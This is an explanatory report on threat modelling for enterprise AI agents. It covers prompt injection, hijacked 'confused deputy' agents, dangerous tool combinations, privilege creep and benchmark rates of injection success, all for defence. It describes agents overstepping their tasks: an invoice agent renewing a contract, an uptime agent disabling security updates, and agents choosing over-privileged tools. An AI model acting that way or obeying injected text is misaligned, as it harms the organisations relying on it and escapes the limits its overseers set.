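# Threat modelling for autonomous AI agents with broad tool access

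## What are a threat model, an enterprise AI agent and ordinary malware?

Threat modelling is the systematic search for what could go wrong in a system. It is an established practice in computer security, and threat modelling for AI agents applies it to software whose steps are not fixed in advance. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to read mail, query databases, write code and pay suppliers, often with little supervision, and criminal and state groups use agents to attack those companies. Companies built most of their defences to stop hostile code and the people who direct it. Whether those defences still work depends on how agents differ from hostile code and human attackers.

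### Threat modelling

A threat model is a structured description of what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, how they could do so, and what defences are in place. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the answer was good enough. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, values the questions as a common language for people across a business and says they organise most modern threat modelling.

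To answer the first question, a team that follows the UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* draws a map of the system's components, the interfaces through which files and requests pass, and the trust boundaries between components. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a part the team trusts less to a part it trusts more, so they should be checked as they cross.

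Suppose the system pays a company's suppliers. The assets are the money and the suppliers' bank details. The adversaries include an outside fraudster and a dishonest clerk. One path runs from a forged invoice in the shared mailbox to a bank transfer. It crosses a trust boundary where the mailbox, which anyone can write to, feeds the payment system, which only staff should control. A control on that path might be to require a second signature for payments above a certain sum. Other methods start from the data. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft US government guide, describes how to select particular data within a system and model attacks and defences around it.

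The Government Security Group also tells teams to repeat threat modelling whenever a design change affects security and to include non-malicious failures, both of which are important for agents.

Teams often use a checklist or a catalogue to work out what can go wrong. STRIDE, which Microsoft uses in its development process, sorts threats into spoofing (using someone else's login), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is a knowledge base of what real intruders do. MITRE's *Get Started* explains that ATT&CK is organised by tactics, which are an intruder's reasons for acting, and techniques, which are the ways the intruder achieves those aims. The part that covers corporate networks and cloud services held 15 tactics and 227 techniques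 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE warns against treating full coverage of the catalogue as the goal, because it documents only behaviour that someone has already observed.

### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an agent into a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning, together with the triggers that start its work and the privileges that let it carry that work out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the example of processing a supplier's invoice, an ordinary task that shows how these parts fit together. A typical run might go like this.

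An email with an invoice attached reaches the accounts mailbox. Its arrival is the trigger, the event that starts the agent without anyone pressing a button. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, memory and working environment. It gathers the company's standing instructions, the text of the email and the invoice, then sends them to the model, which may run on a provider's servers.

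The model interprets what it receives and chooses what to do, but it can only produce output for the harness to act on. Some of that output is a request to use a tool, which is a function the harness offers the model through a structured interface. Tools can search purchase orders, read a contract, send an email or submit a payment. Here the model requests the purchase order whose number appears on the invoice. The harness runs the search and returns the result, and the model compares the two amounts.

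The search works only because the harness has a credential, a key or token that the purchasing database accepts. OpenAI advises companies to give each task its own token and to exchange that token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action. It also advises keeping those credentials out of the text the model sees. But the Australian Signals Directorate observes that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design an agent, such as by letting an email assistant write to any inbox.

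Memory carries material from one step to the next and, in many agents, from one session to the next. The invoice agent might find a stored note that this supplier bills in two halves, which explains why the invoice covers half the order, and then add a note that the first bill has arrived. The model requests the payment, and the payment system checks the sum against its limit and sends the money. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the action and updates the stored state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

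No programmer specified that sequence. OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and a conventional program doing the same job. The program applies fixed rules and stops when they don't cover a case. The employee notices something odd and decides whether to ask someone. The agent can adapt to an incomplete file as the employee can, and at software speed, but it may continue where either of the others would have stopped.

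This flexibility makes the trust boundaries more important. Dehghantanha places one where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches anything that can execute it, and treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. The supplier's email crosses the first boundary, where an outsider's words can influence the model's choices, and the payment request crosses the second.

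Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on together, with no reliable separation between them.

OpenAI advises tracing the path from low-trust content to a consequential act and looking for an independent boundary along it, meaning a control outside the agent that limits the effect whatever the agent decides. The limit in the payment system is one such boundary. The harness is a poor candidate because it does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

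An agent also adds to the assets a company needs to protect. Besides data, credentials and machines, Dehghantanha counts the integrity of the agent's behaviour, meaning that the agent follows only the company's goals and policies. Protecting a conventional payment program's code from changes mostly protects its behaviour too, but an agent's behaviour can change while all its program files stay the same.

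### Malware and ransomware

Malware is software with a harmful purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has several definitions. One is a program that someone inserts into a system, usually covertly, to compromise the data, the applications or the system itself. Another is software that an adversary designs and operates to violate a computer's security.

Conventional malware works under several constraints. Its author writes the code before the attack, so inside the victim's network the program does only what the author provided for. Someone has to deliver it, for example through a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw. It then has to persist, which MITRE's *Persistence* defines as keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. For anything beyond its built-in routine, it also needs instructions from outside, sent over a channel called command and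 control. A worm can spread without an operator, but it still follows its author's plan. These constraints give defenders things to look for, such as a file to scan, a new startup entry or a connection to an unfamiliar server.

The textbook picture already fits only a minority of what defenders see. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) classes 82% of the security vendor's 2025 detections as malware-free, with intruders using valid credentials and approved software connections. The figure counts detections rather than breaches and comes from only one vendor. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, similarly describes break-ins in the second quarter of 2026 that increasingly looked like normal logins or authorised administration. Coveware saw command and control in 69% of its cases,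 mostly through legitimate remote-access tools.

Comparing AI agents only with malware makes some of the problems they pose for defenders look newer than they are. Like an agent, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave no malicious file and acts under an identity that the company trusts.

Ransomware is malware that criminals run as a business. In its original form, it encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals charge for the means to decrypt them. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a report by the EU police agency Europol, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and describes an elaborate division of labour. Access brokers sell a way into a company's network. Platform operators rent out the malware, along with tools for keeping access to the network, storage for stolen data, help with negotiation, sites for publishing the data if the victim doesn't pay, and money laundering.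 Affiliates carry out the attacks and give the platform a share of the ransom. Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom. DragonForce, another group, will analyse the stolen data and prepare call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the payment. Some closed groups, such as Cl0p, buy few outside services and carry out the attacks themselves.

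In an attack of this kind, the attackers typically break in, move between machines, copy data out, sometimes encrypt files, and then negotiate. Coveware found movement between machines in 76% of its cases for the quarter, and data theft also in 76%. It describes the intrusions as hands-on-keyboard work. The malware is one part of an operation that takes a lot of human time.

Encryption probably still gives criminals a stronger hold on a typical victim than the threat of publication does. Europol reports that the pressure has shifted towards publication, because companies now cope better with losing data than with having it made public, and that many victims are more willing to pay to prevent a leak. However, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting it. In a survey by the security vendor Sophos (2026), 56% of attacks still ended in encryption, and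 48% of the victims whose data the attackers encrypted paid. The two samples differ, since Coveware counts its own clients and Sophos surveys organisations, but the gap in payment rates is wide.

Theft can still pay very well. Coveware's average payment rose to $1,880,612 in the quarter while the median halved to $150,000. The firm attributes the difference to a few very large payments over stolen data, several of them from law firms. Those victims paid for a promise to delete the data, and such promises are not always kept. After police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, it emerged that the group had kept data it had promised to delete.

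### Three cases

People use "agent attack" for at least three different situations, and the defences differ for each.

An attacker's agent is one that a criminal or state group runs against others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations into real misuse and maps the attacks onto ATT&CK. Its findings cast doubt on the common habit of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. In October 2026 MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK as a campaign. "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a person asking a chatbot for code to an agent running most of an intrusion. An attacker's agent fits NIST's wording about software that an adversary designs and operates, but it need not fit the wording about a program inserted into the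 victim's system, because the model and harness can run outside that system throughout.

A hijacked agent is a company's own agent that an outsider has redirected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies call this a confused deputy: a trusted program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity. None of NIST's definitions of malware covers the agent itself, which the company installed openly and for an honest purpose.

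An overstepping agent is a company's own agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infers that invoice processing depends on it, and tries to renew it. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and signing contracts is not part of the agent's task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a starker example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

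| Case | Who supplies the intent | Where the access comes from | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional malware | Its author, in code written beforehand, and an operator who sends orders | A deceptive email, an unpatched flaw, stolen credentials or a broker | Malicious files, startup changes, traffic to the operator |
| Attacker's agent | A criminal or state group sets the goal; the model chooses the steps | The same routes as for malware or a human intruder | Logins, commands and sometimes malware; the agent itself may never enter the victim's network |
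| Hijacked agent | An outsider, through content the agent reads or a tool it depends on | The company, which granted it for legitimate work | Normal-looking log entries under the agent's identity, the planted content, perhaps altered memory |
| Overstepping agent | The company sets a legitimate goal; the agent misjudges what the goal permits | The company, which granted it for legitimate work | A record of permitted actions and their effect, such as a contract nobody approved |

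The cases can combine, as when an attacker's agent writes the email that hijacks a company's agent. When it is unclear how to classify an incident, the source of the intent usually settles it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical employee outside the privileged IT group who asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The employee works inside the company but has no authority to give the order, so this counts as a hijacked agent. An intruder who copies an agent's access token and uses it from another machine has not redirected the agent. That is theft of a non-human identity (an account, key or token that software uses), a problem older than agents.

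The overstepping agent fits the standard catalogues worst. In the subscription example, nobody used a false identity, altered data, denied an action, leaked information or blocked a service, and the agent already had the privilege it used, so none of the six STRIDE categories applies. ATT&CK has no natural entry for the case either, because it records what adversaries do and there is no adversary here. Threat modelling is broader than these two aids, and a team following the Government Security Group's instruction to consider non-malicious failures could include the renewal, but a team that works only from a list of attackers would overlook it.

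## What can an agent reach through its tools?

A hijacked or overstepping agent can do only what its tools and credentials allow, so the attack surface of a company's agent is everything those tools and credentials can reach. An agent with no tools might mislead the person who reads its output, but it can't pay an invoice or delete a record.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, ties an agent's attack surface to its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. A tool that reads the open web makes the agent more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and tools that send email or money give it a way to carry them out.

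An agent can often reach the same data by several routes. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's Google login, or a code tool that holds the right token. If a company removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser logged in, the agent can still open the user's Drive.

General-purpose tools are hard to review because a tool that controls a browser or runs commands can reach whatever the account behind it can reach. A reviewer can describe the reach of a narrower tool, such as one that looks up purchase orders, in a sentence. Stein collected 177,436 public tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, from servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over that period, tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing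 it, rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general tools that operate a browser or a computer. Stein estimates use from downloads, which may differ from what agents did, and the figures leave out tools that companies build privately.

Most of what agents did with their access in early 2026 was mild. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The data come from one provider, whose own model classified the calls. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and a threat model has to cover what an agent could do as well as what it usually does.

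### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's enterprise guide, published in August 2026, offers three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

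The guide applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad, because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. Suppose a member of staff must approve every reply. The agent can still read the same records, but if replies were its only way to send information out, its maximum completed effect without approval would be an unsent draft. If it can also search the web or add notes that customers can see, the maximum completed effect is still a disclosure, because the approval step closes only one route.

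OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data an agent can access and the effects it can have outside the system. Suppose a company's agent can open all 40,000 of its cases, although each task concerns only one. If the company only requires approval for replies, the agent could still expose all 40,000 cases through a route the company overlooked. If the company also restricts the agent to the case it is working on, that route could expose only that case.

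The maximum completed effect also depends on whether whoever makes the independent decision actually examines the request. In August 2026 Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, reported on a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the requests they were approving. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which the company was making the default in its coding agent, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison finds it plausible that automatic review works better than constant requests for approval, since people tire of clicking. A limit inside the payment system avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention.

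### Safe tools in dangerous combinations

Reading mail, looking up a contract and sending a message are ordinary tasks for an agent, but they are dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) describes the dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an outsider's hidden instructions to retrieve private data and send it out.

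Sometimes a single tool server supplies the whole combination. Willison's example is a server from the code-hosting site GitHub that could read comments anyone could post publicly, open private code and publish proposed changes. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, so outward channels are easy to miss. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outward channel. But when a customer connects tools from several suppliers, there may be no supplier that has examined the combination.

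*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 tool servers offering 90,200 tools. The scan repeatedly flagged risks from tools used in combination. In some cases, one tool checked its input properly, but another on the same server offered a way around the check. The scanner's findings are unconfirmed, so they can't establish how common the problem is, but they support OpenAI's advice to review each capability both alone and in combination.

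Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, crediting Willison and a similar rule from the Chromium browser project. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter a record or make a payment, for instance) or communicate externally.

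An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to validate what it does.

The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads suppliers' email, consults contracts and purchase orders, and submits payments. It can't do its job without accepting mail from outsiders, and it can't check an invoice without the purchase order, so the practical place for a control is the payment. The control could be, for example, a limit, a list of approved bank accounts or a second signature.

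Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft, while the rule also covers agents that change things. He then added a correction, because Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. An agent with both can do harm without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website could deface the site. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security principles, and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it doesn't solve. The rule would not have stopped the subscription renewal, which involved no hostile content.

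The number of possible paths for data theft grows quickly as an agent gains access to more sources, stores and channels. If any untrusted source can influence what the agent reads from any sensitive store, and any outward channel can carry the result, an agent with 4 such sources, 5 stores and 3 channels has 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible paths.

| Change to the agent | Sources × stores × channels | Possible paths |
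|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 5 × 3 | 60 |
| Close two outward channels | 4 × 5 × 1 | 20 |
| Remove two untrusted sources | 2 × 5 × 3 | 30 |
| Remove two sensitive stores | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| Add a browser that reads pages and submits forms | 5 × 5 × 4 | 100 |

Closing two channels helps most here because there are only three. The company approved just one new tool, the browser, but it adds 40 paths because it is both a source and a channel. The count doesn't measure how likely any path is, and a thief needs only one of the 20 that remain. It does show how much a tool-by-tool review leaves unexamined.

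The count also assumes that every path runs through one agent. Dividing the work among several agents removes paths only if the agents don't pass material to one another. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents in high-performance computing, describes how a disclosure can be spread across ordinary-looking actions: one agent writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends the material to an approved outside model.

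Outward channels are usually the easiest to cut. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests but doesn't try to keep hostile instructions out of what the model reads. Willison approves because the limits are fixed rules that don't rely on a model to judge each case. The mode removes some functions, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

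Models that resist hidden instructions would make these combinations less dangerous. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Anthropic models with automatic review switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers agents that lack harmful access. That seems right, because even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. A real attacker can also keep trying things the test did not include.

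### The confused deputy

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an intruder takes over an agent through a minor tool. The agent is so useful to the intruder because the organisation gave it broad access to reduce friction and evaluated its permissions only at first deployment, and because other agents later came to rely on its outputs and trust its actions.

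The procurement agent is authorised to approve payments. When a payment request arrives, the finance system checks the agent's authority, but nothing checks whether the party behind the request has the same authority. This makes the agent a confused deputy, because its own authority is confused with that of whoever is directing it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent tools, adds that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. An attack that starts with a minor tool can therefore cause a major loss.

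One remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of the person it is serving. The patching agent could then not have deleted the firewall logs when the employee outside the privileged IT group asked it to clean them up, because that employee lacked permission to delete them. The remedy is weaker when the person has wide access. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* describes a researcher who belongs to two projects. Hidden instructions could lead an agent working on one project to read the other's data and disclose it through an approved channel. The account's permissions would allow the read because the researcher is a member of both projects.

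OpenAI separates an agent's access to a tool from its authority to use it for a task, so connecting a tool does not permit the agent to use every capability the tool exposes. Many tool servers don't yet make even coarser distinctions, such as between one caller and another. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports a large survey of MCP servers, which commonly reused an earlier authorisation without checking who was now calling. The flaw appeared in mature projects as well as new ones.

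### How access grows

Privilege creep is the gradual build-up of access beyond what a task needs. It can begin at the design stage. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Privilege creep continues through updates. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more permissions as they gain features and keep them all after the features are removed. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, so the agent's reach grows without anyone at the company using it deciding to extend it.

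Experiments suggest that agents often use access they don't need, which makes creep more of a concern. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test in which an agent can complete its task with a low-privilege tool but also has a more powerful one available. Mainstream models commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after the low-privilege tool had temporarily failed. General safety training did not reliably carry over to these choices.

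A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), ran all 544 of the benchmark's scenarios on eight models. Labelling each tool with its privilege reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the over-privileged choice until the agent had tried the standard tools. The study therefore presents labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them. A temporary fault in one tool can be enough to make an overstepping agent use access it had left unused.

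The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief can then use the agent's identity without going through the agent, bypassing any restraint in its instructions. If several agents share a key, nobody can tell from the logs which one acted, and cancelling the key stops them all. An intruder can also keep access through keys that remain valid after a task ends.

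Permissions can also become out of date while an agent is running. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on its stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check for every request. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

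### How much access company agents hold

The most detailed survey of 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, including 53% who agreed only "somewhat".

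Respondents' answers about how their companies set up agents are probably more reliable than their answers about risk, because they concern facts rather than opinions. Respondents could name more than one arrangement. Of these, 52% used an identity belonging to an application or workload, 43% used shared or generic service accounts, and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. When asked how they usually determine an agent's access, just 18% cited the agent's own permissions and 23% cited those of the person making the request. Just over half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system.

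A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. 32% of organisations could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The survey's summary describes the other 68% as unable to clearly distinguish them, which overstates the result.

Other vendor-sponsored surveys had similar findings. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, gives the 33% as a share of agents instead of organisations. The rest relied on broader standing permissions that someone reviewed periodically,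 rarely or never. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what the agents could access.

Data Centre Solutions' *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* reports a survey by the access-control vendor Teleport, in which 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had incidents, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege (giving systems only the access each task requires). This correlation does not establish that excess access caused the incidents. Careful companies may have fewer incidents for other reasons, and a company that has had an incident is more likely to discover that its systems had too much access.

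The largest dataset measures people's permissions, which agents may inherit. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with the data-security company Cyera, analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days, an average of 1,500 permissions each. Workers used 4% of their permissions and accessed 9% of the sensitive data open to them, and 31% of workers could modify or delete such data. The report defines a permission as a type of action on a type of resource, so opening one document in 90 days counts as using the permission to read documents. Leaving other documents unopened therefore doesn't lower the 4% figure, although a 90-day window would miss yearly tasks. Oso sells access controls for agents, so it has an interest in the result.

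Although none of these sources directly measures what a representative set of company agents can reach, they support the conclusion that many agents work under borrowed identities and that the people who lend those identities have far more access than they use. A common benchmark therefore seems too generous. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, recommends that a compromised agent should create no more exposure than a compromised user. If a typical user leaves 96% of permissions unused, an agent could meet that standard and still have far more access than its task requires.

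### Access that malware has to steal

Malware generally starts on one machine, with the permissions of the account that ran it. To reach other machines, as intruders did in most of Coveware's extortion cases, the malware or its operator has to steal a credential, exploit another flaw or buy access. Most of CrowdStrike's detections are malware-free intrusions, but even these use valid credentials that someone first had to obtain.

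An outsider who hijacks an agent can avoid much of that work. The procurement agent already has access to email, contracts and payments because its job is to connect them. The Australian Signals Directorate compares a compromised agent to an insider threat, since it has legitimate access and can appear to function normally. The agent is more like a deceived employee than malware, but it works at software speed and may hold permissions in systems that few employees would use together.

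The hijacker also faces some limits. Controlling an agent through text is unreliable, since the model may ignore or misread it. The hijacker can also reach only what the agent can reach, unless they find a further weakness. An intruder at a keyboard isn't limited in this way and can keep looking for more access.

Unlike a company's own agents, an attacker's agent starts outside the company, as a human intruder does, and has to find a way in. Removing unused permissions from the company's agents limits the damage when one is hijacked or oversteps, but it hinders an attacker's agent only if that agent takes over one of the company's agents or steals its credentials.

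## How can an outsider take over a company's own agent?

An outsider can take over a company's agent without a stolen password, either by planting instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection) or by supplying or tampering with a tool it uses. Prompt injection may require only an email. An agent that processes invoices, for example, has to open mail from strangers.

### Why a model can't tell who is speaking

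The harness sends the model the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens from the email arrive in the same form as tokens from the instructions.

Developers try to keep the company's instructions separate from outside content. The harness can put labels around outside content, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority over anything in an email. But the model learns this priority as a tendency that holds most of the time, but not always. Security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give the underlying reason in an essay quoted by Willison (2025): "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

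Other computer systems have mechanisms to stop data from being run as instructions. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. Databases can be vulnerable to SQL injection, a problem much like prompt injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a command. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, in which the program first sends the database a command with gaps, then sends the user's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text as data whatever it contains.

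This works because a database's language has a formal grammar that defines what counts as a command, and English has no such grammar. An invoice is a request to pay, so a filter that removed every request from incoming mail would also remove the invoices the agent is meant to process.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches new code and executes it. The comparison explains why a company can't simply forbid outside text from influencing its agent. The agent has to be influenced by some of that text, such as documentation that tells it how to use a tool.

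Prompt injection is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. The maker can fix an ordinary flaw by correcting the faulty code and checking that the input that caused the trouble no longer does, and customers who install the update are then safe from that flaw. Because prompt injection has no faulty lines to correct, the maker can retrain the model to make it less likely to follow injected instructions, but nobody can test it on every sentence an outsider might write.

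The two kinds of weakness can occur together. In May 2026, mrdecentralize reported in *AI Agent Security Weekly* that Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft framework for building agents, had two catalogued flaws that could let injected text run commands on the agent's machine. A patch can prevent the model's output from triggering those commands, but it can't stop the model from following the injected text, and the agent still has all the tools the company gave it.

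### How often injection succeeds

The most useful current figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan built it with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The company held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then kept the attacks that worked on many of the models. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unauthorised payment. They target agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen.

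Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate for attackers, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a similar set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies' figures are only roughly comparable because the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's specific defences against injection, but with filters for other misuse that pass some requests to an older model. OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra only as "safeguards-enabled". Anthropic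 has since replaced Fable 5.1, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Anthropic reported results only for models that the competitors had not attacked directly, because attacks tend to work better against the model they were written for. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real attacker can tailor attacks to the model the company uses. Anthropic also warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

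Attacks have succeeded much more often in tests where the attacker adapts. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's result for an agent that works through a web browser. Before safeguards were applied, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 test environments. VentureBeat warned against comparing this with another developer's robustness score of 0.963, which came from testing against known attacks in one kind of setting.

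An earlier VentureBeat article reported attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. The attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Google has published less. Its Gemini 3 launch materials described stronger resistance to injection but gave no number, according to VentureBeat. SecurityWeek reported on Google DeepMind research on older models, which used an automated attacker that revised its attempts. In an email scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

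| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed set of attacks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mixed tasks | Fixed set of attacks | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Fixed set of attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | Fixed set of attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
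| Anthropic browser agent, before safeguards | Adaptive | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | Repeated attempts | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding, no safeguards | Repeated attempts | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |

An agent's risk of being taken over can depend as much on the kind of work it does as on the model behind it. Given 15 attempts, attackers had a success rate against Fable 5.1 of 4.1% when the agent controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. A company whose invoice agent looks up orders through a narrow tool is therefore probably safer than one whose agent clicks through suppliers' websites, even if both use the same model.

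Academic research doesn't yet fill the gaps in the companies' figures. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 benchmarks and 22 studies that attacked agents and released materials such as code or data. Most of the evidence concerned single agents. Few studies tested defences against an adaptive attacker, and the studies' measures of success were hard to compare.

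### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attack with a 1% success rate is likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can try it enough times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, that probability is about 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100).

If the company switches to a model that is ten times as resistant, so that each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That is about ten times as many as before, which may take little extra effort when each attempt is an email. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who sends one email to each of many companies and doesn't care which agent follows it.

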